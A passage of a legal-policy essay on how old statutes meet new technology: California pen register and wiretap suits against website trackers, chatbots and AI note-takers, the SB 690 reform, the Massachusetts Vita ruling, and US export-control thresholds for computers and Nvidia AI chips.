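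Plaintiffs then applied the argument to ordinary websites. When someone opens a page, a script on it may tell the browser to contact an advertising or analytics company. The request carries the visitor's IP address so that the reply can reach the visitor, and the company may store the address in a cookie, a small file in the browser. Plaintiffs call the script a "process" and the IP address "addressing" information, so they don't have to prove that the software captured contents, as a wiretap claim would require. Rijo reports that claims under section 638.51 rose from about 600 to nearly 4,000 after February 2025. Lawyers profited from the definition's breadth by bringing other people's software within it, which is the reverse of avoidance.

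### How judges have read the copy

Federal trial judges mostly accepted the theory. In *Shah v. Fandom* (2024), the website's owner warned that the claim would "unsettle the basic operating rules of the internet". According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Recent California State Court Wins for Defendants in Website Tracking Cases*, the court replied that an IP address is addressing information and that only the legislature could narrow the statute. In January 2026 another federal judge refused to let a website owner appeal early because, in words quoted in Mealey's *Interlocutory Review Denied Following Ruling On Website Tracker As Pen Register* (2026), "every federal court to tackle the CIPA [California Invasion of Privacy Act] applicability question" had rejected the owner's position.

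State trial judges were more divided, and those who rejected the claims gave two main reasons. One was that every website has to receive IP addresses. In *Casillas v. Transitions Optical* (2024), quoted in Inside Class Actions' *Court Holds CIPA's Pen Register Provision Does Not Impose Liability* (2024), the judge wrote that capturing an IP address is "what happens every time any user accesses any website". That is a good reason to protect a site that records addresses in order to send pages, but a weaker one to protect a script that sends addresses to another company, since the page would load without the script.

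The other reason was that the statute concerns telephones. In *Blaker v. NetScout Systems* (May 2026), which Washington Legal Foundation (2026) describes in a survey of recent rulings, Judge Gary Roberts held that the provisions apply "to telephonic communications and not to software on a commercial website". He relied partly on the requirement that a court order identify a "telephone line". Congress had broadened the matching federal phrase to "telephone line or other facility" in 2001, but California kept the older one. Roberts used this remnant of the mechanism-based law to limit the function-based definition. Other state judges have taken a different approach. In a 2024 case about TikTok software, Murphy (2024), in *Tentative Ruling*, accepted that the complaint alleged everything the statute required: a prohibited device and no court order.

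Plaintiffs in federal court also had to show a concrete injury. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that a person whose movements on a shopping site had been tracked had not shown one. Inside Class Actions' *Court Applies Popa to Dismiss CIPA Pen Register Claim* (2025) reports that a judge used this reasoning to dismiss a suit against the news site Politico. State courts do not apply the federal injury rule, so plaintiffs who could not sue in federal court could still sue there. But federal courts were the main source of the broader reading of the definition, and plaintiffs in state court faced a greater risk of the narrow one.

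The California Court of Appeal took up the question in a suit by Sean Rose against the owner of the entertainment news site Variety. Rose's lawyers, Ostrowski and Bennett (2026), argued in *Real Party in Interest's Consolidated Answer to Amici Curiae Briefs* that applying the statute's plain wording would not make the Internet illegal. The statute has exceptions for providers operating their services and for users who consent.

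In *Variety Media, LLC v. Superior Court*, a tentative ruling issued in August 2026, the California Court of Appeal accepted that the definition covers online communications. The legislature had copied federal wording that already applied to the Internet so that the state's police could comply with federal law. If judges limited the state definition to telephones, officers collecting Internet records could face federal liability despite following the state's procedure. The court also thought that decades of federal decisions had given website owners fair warning. That is doubtful, since most of those decisions concerned police investigations and even the legislature had not noticed the problem.

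Yet the court tentatively found for Variety on a narrower point. A pen register historically recorded where a call was going, and a trap and trace device recorded where one came from. The court therefore limited pen registers to information likely to identify a communication's destination. A visitor's IP address identifies the communication's source, so Rose's complaint failed, though the court would let him rewrite it. He could try to prove that the trackers recorded which site he was visiting. A plaintiff could also call the same script a trap and trace device, as the plaintiff in *NetScout* did, because that definition concerns the source. The distinction made sense when a machine at the telephone exchange recorded calls in one direction, but every packet of a web request carries both the source and destination addresses. The ruling is not binding, and the judges may change it in their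 final opinion.

### Who may sue

The legislature acted before the appeals courts had settled the question. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 690* (2026), which both houses had passed in August with no votes against. From January 2027, private people can no longer sue under section 638.51 over conduct on a website or app. The change also applies to pending claims in suits filed during the previous two years.

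The reform does not change the definition. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) explains that an earlier draft would have removed technologies used for a "commercial business purpose" from the definitions of both devices, which would have exempted almost any company that tracked people for profit. Under the enacted version, the conduct remains unlawful and the state's attorney general can still act against it. A shop owner still can't be certain whether the analytics script on her site is an illegal pen register, but private individuals can no longer sue her for $5,000 over it.

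Whether the lawsuits went beyond the statute's purpose depends on how one defines that purpose. The 2015 legislature was thinking about police and did not intend the claims against websites. But the Act as a whole protects Californians from covert surveillance, and a company that secretly profiles what someone reads is closer to that concern than a shop that counts its visitors. Ortiz (2026), in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street's outrage against California privacy law*, reports that a bill promoted as relief for small businesses also shields the largest technology companies.

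Plaintiffs' lawyers have already begun to change their claims. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, expect many of them to recast pen register claims as claims under the state's wiretapping section, which requires them to show that a tracker captured the contents of a communication in transit.

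## State recording laws, chatbots and AI note-takers

Those plaintiffs are turning to section 631 of the California Penal Code, the wiretapping section of the California Invasion of Privacy Act of 1967. Legislative Intent Service's *Penal Code Section 631* (2025) traces some of the section's wording to an 1862 state law on the telegraph. Federal law and most states allow people to record a conversation if one party agrees. California and about ten other states, including Massachusetts, generally require everyone's consent, or at least their knowledge.

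That rule is easy to apply to a person with a tape recorder, but much harder to apply to a shop whose website or telephone line runs on another company's software, because a court has to decide whether the software company is a third party listening in.

### From telegraph wires to cellular phones

Section 631 has two main prohibitions. Its wire clause forbids tapping a "telegraph or telephone wire, line, cable, or instrument", which is a mechanism-based definition. Its reading clause forbids reading a message, or trying to learn its contents, "while the same is in transit" without the consent of all parties. The reading clause mentions neither telegraph nor telephone, so it can cover e-mail and web traffic, but like interception under federal law, it depends on timing. Two further clauses prohibit using information obtained in these ways and helping others obtain it.

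Section 632 protects confidential conversations, whether in person or by telephone. A conversation is confidential if a party reasonably expects that nobody is overhearing or recording it. The section excludes radio communication, which left the protection of mobile calls in doubt, so the legislature added a section for each new kind of phone.

| Section | Year | What it forbids without everyone's consent | Main limit |
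|---|---|---|---|
| 631 | 1967 | Tapping a telephone or telegraph wire, or reading a message in transit | Does not apply to a party to the conversation |
| 632 | 1967 | Recording or eavesdropping on a conversation | The conversation must be confidential |
| 632.5 | 1985 | Intercepting a cellular call | The eavesdropper must act maliciously |
| 632.6 | 1990 | Intercepting a cordless call | The eavesdropper must act maliciously |
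| 632.7 | 1992 | Recording a cellular or cordless call | Applies to listed combinations of telephones |

Section 632.7 requires neither malice nor confidentiality, but it lists the calls it covers, such as one between a cellular phone and a landline. Plaintiffs have tried to apply it to messages typed into a website's chat window on a smartphone. Many federal judges have rejected these claims because a web server is not a telephone.

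Violations are crimes, but in practice private lawsuits matter more. Plaintiffs under these sections can claim $5,000 per violation, as the pen register plaintiffs did, or three times their losses if that is more.

### Tape recorders and eavesdropping friends

Two California decisions about telephones govern most of the cases about software. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own call with a device plugged into his telephone and later played the tape to someone else. An appeals court held that he had not violated section 631, because only an outsider can listen secretly to a conversation. Section 632 has no such exception for participants, so someone who secretly records their own confidential call still violates it. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman asked a friend to listen on an extension while she spoke to her former husband. The California Supreme Court held that the friend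 could be liable, because people have a right to control who hears their words first-hand.

When a website uses outside software, courts must decide which case the software company resembles. Many sites use session replay, a service that records a visitor's typing, clicks and scrolling so that the site's owner can play the visit back. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), visitors sued a weight-loss company and its session replay supplier, FullStory. Judge Laurel Beeler held that FullStory was like the tape recorder in *Rogers*, because it stored Noom's data and let Noom analyse them, and the visitors did not allege that FullStory used the data itself. Under this tool test, a supplier that works only for its client counts as part of the client.

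Judge Charles Breyer of the same federal trial court, the Northern District of California, rejected that approach in *Javier v. Assurance IQ, LLC* (2023). Florentino Javier had given details of his health in a web form for a life insurance quote, and ActiveProspect's TrustedForm software recorded what he did on the page. Breyer held that ActiveProspect was an outsider if it was capable of using the recording for its own purposes, whether or not it did. He still dismissed the case because Javier had sued too late. A few weeks earlier, another judge of the same court had treated the same software as a tape recorder.

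Breyer had a good argument from the structure of section 631, which punishes the use of intercepted information in a separate clause. If reading a message were unlawful only when the reader also used it, that clause would add nothing. The court in *Ribas* had not asked what the friend meant to do with the conversation either. But the friend had actually heard it, unlike a supplier that could open a recording and never does. Section 631 also does not contain the word "capable".

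### Liability for unused abilities

The capability test is a function-based definition that depends on what a company could do. Its effects became clearer once the software could hold a conversation. In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers of companies including Verizon and Home Depot sued over Google's Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers through a virtual agent. When a human employee takes the call, it can also transcribe the conversation and suggest replies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed an early version of the claim but allowed an amended one to continue in February 2025.

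Google promised in its terms not to train its models on customers' data without their permission. *Google May Be Unlawfully Eavesdropping with AI, According to Federal Court* (Ravia and Hammer, 2025) explains that the technical ability to use the data may be enough even if a contract restricts that use. Lin also refused to limit the law to landline calls because smartphones had become so common that doing so would defeat its purpose, according to MLex's *Google fails to dismiss amended claims in US wiretap case* (2025).

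A supplier's contract terms can still count against it. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Eliza Taylor called a Domino's restaurant in Delano, California, and gave her name, address and card number to an automated voice run by ConverseNow, whose AI assistants take orders for more than a thousand restaurants. Judge Susan Illston adopted the capability test and refused to dismiss the case. She relied mainly on ConverseNow's website and privacy policy, which described using calls to improve its products. She added that a company needs only the ability to use a call for itself to violate the wire or reading clause, and that actually using it is a further violation.

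Several suppliers of chat software had escaped these claims because the plaintiffs could not point to such a statement. In a case against Salesforce, a judge dismissed the claim in 2023 but let it proceed in 2024. The software was the same, but the plaintiff had added details of how the company trained its AI on conversations. Under the capability test, a promise not to use data therefore gives a supplier little protection, and a plaintiff can use a sentence reserving the right to use the data as strong evidence.

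Technical restrictions may not be enough either. In *Torres v. Prudential Financial, Inc.* (2025), Breyer considered TrustedForm again, this time with evidence from inside the company. ActiveProspect could not search its recordings by person or retrieve them in bulk. But a few support employees could log in to customers' accounts and watch recordings, and as far as the evidence showed, they did so only to fix problems. Breyer held that this access counted towards capability. Almost any company that hosts data for others has such employees, so the test comes close to treating every supplier as an outsider, as some judges do explicitly.

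ActiveProspect won anyway because it had not read the visitors' answers, or tried to, while they were in transit. This requirement now protects much of the software that the tool test used to protect, since software that records keystrokes for later viewing does not interpret them. Software that transcribes speech and composes a reply is harder to defend on that ground.

A supplier could avoid liability under the capability test by making itself unable to read the data, for example by processing speech on the customer's own machine or encrypting recordings with a key that only the customer holds. This would be deliberate avoidance, but it would also give callers the privacy the Act is supposed to protect. The business that hires the supplier faces a greater difficulty. A dentist who installs a chat window may be liable for helping an eavesdropper, but she cannot easily find out which of the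 supplier's employees can open her patients' messages.

Federal courts have also limited the capability test by requiring a concrete injury. In July 2026 a judge dismissed *Thele v. Google*, a suit by Gmail, Chat and Meet users who objected that Google had turned on its Gemini AI features by default. According to Inside Class Actions, the judge found no concrete injury because the plaintiffs had described what Gemini could do with their messages but not what it had done. The plaintiffs have since filed a new complaint. *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, an article in a University of Maine law journal, draws a similar lesson from *Popa v. Microsoft*, the shopping-site case. The federal injury requirement does not apply in state court, so an unused capability may still support a lawsuit there.

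### Requests for repair

In 2025, two federal judges responded to these cases by calling for the California legislature to act. In *Gutierrez v. Converse*, a shopper had used a chat window, which ran on Salesforce's software, on the shoe company's website. The Ninth Circuit ruled for Converse because the evidence did not show that Salesforce had read her messages in transit. Judge Jay Bybee, who had written the Street View decision, wrote separately that he would have held that the wire clause, which refers to telephone wires, does not cover the Internet, even when someone goes online with a smartphone, unless the state's appeals courts or legislature say otherwise.

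The Act's history supports Bybee. The legislature added separate sections for cellular and cordless phones, so it evidently did not think the 1967 wording would cover new technology without amendment. But his opinion does not affect the reading clause, on which most website claims now depend.

In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center*, a woman visited the website of a company that treats eating disorders, and a tracking script sent Meta details of her visit. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the Act's wording did not settle whether Meta had read those details in transit or only after they arrived. He applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and ruled for the company. According to Perkins Coie, he urged the legislature "to step up" and said that until it did, courts should generally resolve the Act's many ambiguities the same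 way. Under the capability test, judges had been resolving doubts for plaintiffs. Chhabria's approach gives businesses more certainty, but it leaves people who look for help with an illness unprotected until the legislature acts.

The original draft of SB 690 would have largely settled the matter, because its exemption for a "commercial business purpose" also applied to the wiretapping and recording sections. According to GovBuddy's *SB 690* (2026), that phrase included processing personal information to further a business purpose. A company that listened to calls to train its own AI could probably have claimed the exemption, so the bill would have replaced a rule that covers too many suppliers with one that covered hardly any. Ortiz lists Meta, Amazon, Google and X among the bill's supporters and the ACLU and the National Consumer Law Center among its opponents. She also describes a family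 solar panel business that received a claim for more than $35,000 over its website.

The attempt to change section 631 stalled in 2025, and the enacted version deals only with pen register claims. In his signing message, quoted by WilmerHale, Governor Newsom wrote that the Act contains "other decades-old statutes that are also susceptible to abuse". Pan and colleagues take this as a reference to section 631. The section remains unchanged, and whether a software supplier is an eavesdropper still depends on which judge hears the case.

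### Massachusetts and web browsing

Massachusetts's 1968 wiretap act is about as old, but the state's highest court has resisted extending it. The act forbids secretly hearing or recording "any wire or oral communication". In *Vita vs. New England Baptist Hospital* (2024), the Supreme Judicial Court had to decide whether reading a website is a communication. Kathleen Vita had looked up doctors and medical conditions on the websites of two Boston hospitals. The hospitals had installed Google Analytics and the Meta Pixel, which sent details of her browsing to Google and Meta. She did not claim that anyone had intercepted her patient records or messages to a doctor or nurse.

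The court ruled 5-1 for the hospitals. Justice Scott Kafker found the word "communication", which the act does not define, ambiguous when applied to browsing, so he turned to the legislative history, which concerned secret interception of conversations and messages between people. As quoted in MediaPost's *Online Tracking Doesn't Violate Massachusetts Wiretap Law*, he accepted that the legislature "plainly intended" to cover future technological means of interception, and the court had already applied the act to cell phone calls and text messages in 2013. But he distinguished new ways of intercepting conversations from new activities that might not be conversations at all. Because the act carries prison sentences, he resolved the doubt in the hospitals' favour and left any extension to the legislature.

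Kafker's approach resembles the mischief rule that Finnegan proposes for old statutes. He read the wiretap act to cover new eavesdropping equipment, but limited the communications it protects to the kind that concerned lawmakers in 1968. His reading is clearer than California's capability test, because a hospital can tell whether the act covers its web pages without studying its supplier's contract.

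Justice Dalila Wendlandt dissented, describing the majority as "blinded" by how commonplace such tracking had become, according to CommonWealth Beacon. EPIC, which also criticised the ruling, reports that she thought the hospitals' notices were so misleading that visitors could not have understood what happened to their data. Her best argument is that people reveal as much by what they look up as by what they say. A woman who reads a hospital's page on miscarriage and then its list of obstetricians has given the hospital information that she might not share with her sister. Under the majority's reading, wiretap law protects that information if she messages it to a nurse, but not if only the pages she opens reveal it.

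### Note-takers in meetings

AI note-takers record conversations between people, which is clearly a concern of both states' laws. The best-known case is against Otter.ai, whose software can join a video meeting as a participant and transcribe it. Justin Brewer, who had no Otter account, sued in federal court in California in August 2025, alleging that the software had recorded, without his consent, a Zoom meeting he attended, and that the company used such conversations to train its AI. The claims were still allegations a year later, when Ruehr, in *10 Ways To Avoid Privacy Risks Revealed In AI Notetaker Suits*, advised companies to treat note-takers as tools that capture communications.

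Newer complaints concern software that participants cannot see. In *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (2026), Bleicher and Landis describe *Chamberlain v. Granola*, a suit over a program that captures sound directly from the user's microphone and speakers instead of sending a bot into the meeting. According to the complaint, Granola advertises the absence of a bot as an advantage and makes notices to other participants optional. Nothing suggests that Granola chose this design to escape the recording laws, and the design probably makes its legal position worse, because people who do not know about a note-taker cannot agree to it.

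The plaintiff in *Chamberlain* also relies on the federal Wiretap Act. That law normally allows recording if one participant consents, but not if the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The plaintiff argues in the complaint that violating California's law is such a wrong. If judges accept this, the federal rule of one-party consent would offer note-takers little protection in California.

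*Thompson v. SoundHound AI* concerns a voice agent that answered a call to a Chipotle restaurant. The caller heard that the call would be recorded, but she argues that she was not told that another company was on the line or that it would keep her words to improve its AI. Bleicher and Landis think she omitted federal claims to increase her chances of staying in state court.

Suppose an accountant holds a video call with a client about his debts. Her laptop runs a note-taker that he cannot see and she doesn't mention. It transcribes both people as they speak and sends the text to its supplier, whose terms let it use the text to improve its models.

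If both are in California, the accountant has probably violated section 632, because the client reasonably expected that nobody was recording. Her participation in the call is no defense. If the program deletes the sound immediately and keeps only text, she might argue that she took notes and made no recording, a distinction that did not matter in 1967. The supplier may be liable under section 631. It transcribed the call while it was in progress and reserved the right to use the text, so it would probably count as an outsider under either the tool test or the capability test. The accountant may then be liable for helping it.

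Different contract terms would change the supplier's position but not hers. If the terms barred the supplier from using the text for anything except producing her notes, it would have a good defence under the tool test. Under the capability test, the result might depend on whether its support staff could open the transcript. If the supplier received only a finished recording and transcribed it after the call, it could also argue that it had read nothing in transit.

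If the accountant and the client are both in Massachusetts, *Vita* does not help the accountant, because the 1968 act protects calls like theirs. The act bars participants from recording secretly, even if the conversation is not confidential. In 2001 the state's highest court upheld the conviction of a motorist who had secretly recorded police officers during a traffic stop. The client could claim at least $1,000 and punitive damages without having to prove what the supplier was capable of doing.

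The two laws differ more if the accountant says at the start, "I'm recording this." In California, a client who then carries on would normally be taken to consent to her recording, but perhaps not to the supplier's. In *Javier*, Breyer held that a visitor who expects a website to collect his answers has not thereby agreed to let its software company collect them. In Massachusetts the question is whether the recording was secret. In 2021 the state's highest court ruled against a mayor who had agreed to a recorded interview with a man posing as a newspaper reporter, because the mayor knew he was being recorded, even though he was wrong about who was recording him. The supplier would cite that decision, though the case did not involve a hidden company using the recording for itself.

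A client in Los Angeles can probably rely on California's law even if the accountant is in Boston. In 2006 the California Supreme Court applied that law to brokers in Atlanta who had recorded calls with customers in California, although Georgia allows recording with one party's consent.

Suppose the client calls the accountant's office and an AI agent answers. In California, *Taylor* treats the client as talking to the business and the software company as intercepting the conversation. In Massachusetts, Kafker described the act as protecting conversations and messages between people, but the client has spoken only to a machine. A court could reply that he was trying to reach his accountant and the machine was taking a message for her, but that argument is weaker if the agent answers his question and nobody at the firm hears the call.

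## Numerical limits on exported computers and AI chips

American export controls provide the longest record of legal thresholds set in computing power. Throughout the 1990s, US companies needed a licence to sell countries such as China and Russia a computer that could perform more than a set number of operations per second. The government worried that buyers might use fast computers for purposes such as designing nuclear weapons or breaking codes, and it used speed as a proxy for that risk. The limit applied to a machine's speed, whereas the compute thresholds in recent AI laws apply to the total number of operations used to train a model.

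### Limits that followed the market

Officials measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the limits many times. GAO's 1998 report *Export Controls* describes MTOPS as a measure of raw power that does not show how a machine will perform on a given program.

A January 1996 policy sorted countries into four tiers. Sellers needed no licence to export to the first, mainly Western Europe and Japan, and could sell almost no powerful computers to the fourth, which included Iran and Iraq. The third tier contained about fifty countries, among them China, Russia, India and Israel. Military buyers in this tier had a lower limit than civilian ones, so sellers had to know who the buyer was as well as the machine's speed. The table gives the levels, in MTOPS, above which a sale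 to a third-tier country needed a licence.

| From | Civilian buyer | Military buyer |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 (from January 2000) |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions since 1993, which together raised the limit nearly a thousandfold.

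Ordinary machines exceeded the 1996 limits within four years. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) lists manufacturers' figures for processors on sale that October. AMD's Athlon reached 2,130 MTOPS, and Motorola's G4, which Apple used in its desktop computers, reached 2,469, so either processor alone exceeded the military limit. A computer with eight Intel Pentium III Xeon processors reached 8,983, above the civilian limit. Foreign buyers could also import processors and circuit boards, mostly without a licence, and assemble the machines themselves.

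The government usually raised the limit to just above the speed of the next mass-market machine. Intel expected computers with four and eight Pentium processors to reach 6,250 and 12,251 MTOPS by July 2000, and the limits announced in 1999 were 6,500 and 12,300. In 2002, Defense Department officials told GAO that they had based the limit of 190,000 MTOPS on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on military uses. The President's report listed ten companies expected to be producing servers of about that speed in early 2002, but GAO found that only Unisys was.

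This was drift, since the Pentium was not designed to escape export controls. But raising the limit did not make it serve its purpose again. An Energy Department agency concluded in 2001 that computers of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. Machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the US Defense Department's own needs. The officials' best defence was that export limits cannot keep people from getting computers that anyone can buy.

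Clusters, groups of ordinary computers linked to work on one problem, strengthened that defence. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) records that engineers had built clusters rated at up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit at the time, from readily available parts. GAO concluded that controlling individual machines was ineffective. However, a Defense Department analysis in 2001 found that a cluster did not match a single powerful computer. Experts told GAO that clusters were harder to operate than to build, because operators without a vendor's software had to schedule jobs and move data by hand.

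Congress had tried to keep the limits tied to their purpose. From 1997 it required the President to justify each rise in a report covering foreign supply, all military uses of the computers newly freed from control, and the effect on national security. Ohm recommends that the government similarly have to return to Congress to justify surveillance powers, but the requirement had little effect here. The President's report of August 2000 mentioned 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers up to the new limit. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found the next rise inadequately justified too. The rises went ahead because they did not need Congress's approval.

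MTOPS was also failing as a measure because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and did not account for how fast a machine fetched data from memory or passed it between processors. Experts who met in December 1997 found that real performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two. Replacing the metric took another eight years, partly because it required a change in statute, as the Commerce Secretary told GAO in 2002.

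In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed on a new metric called Adjusted Peak Performance. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, adopted it for the United States in April 2006 through *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). The metric takes a computer's peak rate of floating-point operations on 64-bit numbers and multiplies it by 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop.

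The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that Commerce had licensed 29 computers, with extensive conditions, since 2002, and that 28 of them no longer needed a licence. The limit also needed regular increases under this better metric. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* record increases after presidential reports in 2011 and 2016. By the time BIS turned to AI chips in 2022, the limit was 29 weighted teraflops, almost forty times the 2006 figure.

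### Processing speed and links between chips

The older limits covered whole computers. In October 2022 the government added a limit for single chips, aimed at China's use of AI and supercomputers in weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

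- It could exchange data with other chips, apart from ordinary working memory, at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions.
- Its processing performance was 4,800 or more. This figure was the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it worked on.

BIS would review most applications with a presumption of denial.

The link test was a plausible proxy for whether a chip would be used to train large AI models. Developers train these models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips must repeatedly exchange results. If the links are slow, fast processors spend time waiting.

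The A100, a chip made by Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, narrowly met both conditions, with a processing score of 4,992 and links of 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks Nvidia offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing score but links of 400. In 2023 it cut the links of the newer and much faster H100 from 900 to 400 to make the H800. The H800's processing score was more than three times the limit, but the chip needed no licence because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions.

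Nvidia gave unusually direct evidence of avoidance when it told reporters that the A800 met the government's "clear test for reduced export control" and could not be programmed to exceed it. Its claim about programming addressed the wording of the rule, which covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links.

### Performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced the link test a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). BIS wrote in its replies to comments that it was retaining the transfer rate, but the new definition of controlled chips does not include one. A summary in the National Law Review also treats the test as removed. A link speed of 150 gigabytes per second remained in a separate, lower category that mainly affects sales to countries such as Iran and North Korea.

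The new definition uses two numbers. Total processing performance, or TPP, is a tidier version of the 2022 measure. Exporters had complained that nobody had defined an "operation", so BIS specified one calculation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which explains the 2 in the formula:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit length

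The exporter uses the theoretical peak, adds up all the processing units on the chip and takes whichever bit length gives the highest result. Performance density relates that result to the size of the chip:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The applicable area includes only logic dies, not memory dies, and only those made with the non-planar transistors used in modern manufacturing.

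The A100's published peak is 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 156 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. The die measures 826 square millimetres, so its performance density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.04.

Density matters because a buyer could otherwise replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip falls into the most restricted category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. If Nvidia cut the A100 design in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, which is below 4,800. But the area would also halve, so the density would still be 6.04 and each half would meet the second condition.

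A lower category covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers could export these to non-military buyers in China after notifying BIS, which had 25 days to object.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside every controlled category. It reportedly performed 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 74 × 16 = 2,368. Its die measured 814 square millimetres, so its density was about 2.91. The H20 fell short of the lower category by 32 TPP on one test and by 0.29 in density on the other.

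| Chip | Links (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | 2022 definition | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Covered | Covered |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Not covered | Covered |
| H800 | 400 | about 15,800 | about 19.4 | Not covered | Covered |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Not covered | Not covered |

The 2023 rule also contained a function-based exemption for chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers neither designed nor marketed for data centres. It was meant to protect sales of graphics cards for video games. Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090, exceeded the limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that fell below it.

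### The H20 and H200

In December 2023 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that if a company redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit and enable AI work in China, "I'm going to control it the very next day." The government began controlling exports of Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025, sixteen months after her warning.

The H20 had weak processing but fast links to other chips, and it could read its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100. Memory speed often matters more than processing speed for running a finished language model, because the chip must fetch the model's stored values again for each new piece of text. The 2023 definition measured processing, which suited a rule about training, so it did not cover the H20, which was good at running models.

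In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. This brought back a link-speed test in a new form, but through a private instruction to one company rather than a published rule.

The US government then reversed its policy. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that officials had assured it of licences to sell the H20 in China, and in August it agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales. Chinese authorities meanwhile discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue.

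In January 2026 BIS moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a memory speed of 4,800, fell below both limits. Sellers had to meet conditions, including testing in the United States and a cap linked to American sales. The H200 was still a controlled chip, with more than three times the TPP threshold for the most restricted category. Because BIS had changed how it treated applications without changing the definition, exporters could no longer tell from a chip's numbers whether it could be sold to China.

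### Lawful redesign and smuggling

Nvidia openly sold the A800, H800 and H20, which complied with the rules in force when it designed them. When a commenter argued that companies' compliance programmes made further controls unnecessary, BIS replied that such programmes follow the rules "as they are written".

Smuggling is different, because the definition covers the chip and the seller hides its destination. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. According to prosecutors, people involved replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company. Better wording would not have stopped them, because the definition already covered the chips. Inspections and prosecutions could not have stopped exports of the A800 while it was outside the definition.

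Numerical limits can still be worthwhile despite the redesigns, because they make it clear which chips are covered. Under the 2023 rule, an engineer can work this out from a datasheet. If BIS had instead controlled "chips useful for training military AI", exporters would have had to guess what officials thought, since almost any fast chip is useful to some degree. Nvidia lost this certainty with the April 2025 letter and had to take a charge of about $4.5 billion, mostly for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use.

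A limit can also weaken the chips that reach China even when a company designs around it. The H20 used a die as large as the H100's but had about 15 percent of its total processing performance (TPP), so a Chinese laboratory would need six or seven H20s, and the space and electricity to run them, to match one H100's processing.

A chip redesigned to meet a limit loses more of its value to the buyer when the limit covers something the buyer needs. The A800 and H800 had reduced link speed, which skilled engineers could partly make up for. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, using low-level software it had written to get the most from the slower links. The H20 had reduced processing speed, which is harder to make up for in training but matters less for running models. The case for the bright line is therefore stronger for the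 2023 rule than for the 2022 rule.

### Chips that never enter China

These definitions all apply to shipped chips, so a laboratory in Beijing can avoid them by renting time on chips in, say, Malaysia and using them over the Internet. In 2023 BIS noted reports of Chinese companies using data centres abroad and asked for comments on rules for cloud providers. It also extended licensing to more countries, but mainly to stop chips from passing through them to China. A wider plan of January 2025 would have capped the total TPP that most countries could import, but the new administration announced in May that it would rescind it.

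The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers remote access. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Whether a chip needs a licence now depends partly on who uses it. The change may significantly affect Chinese developers. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese company Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost remote access entirely.

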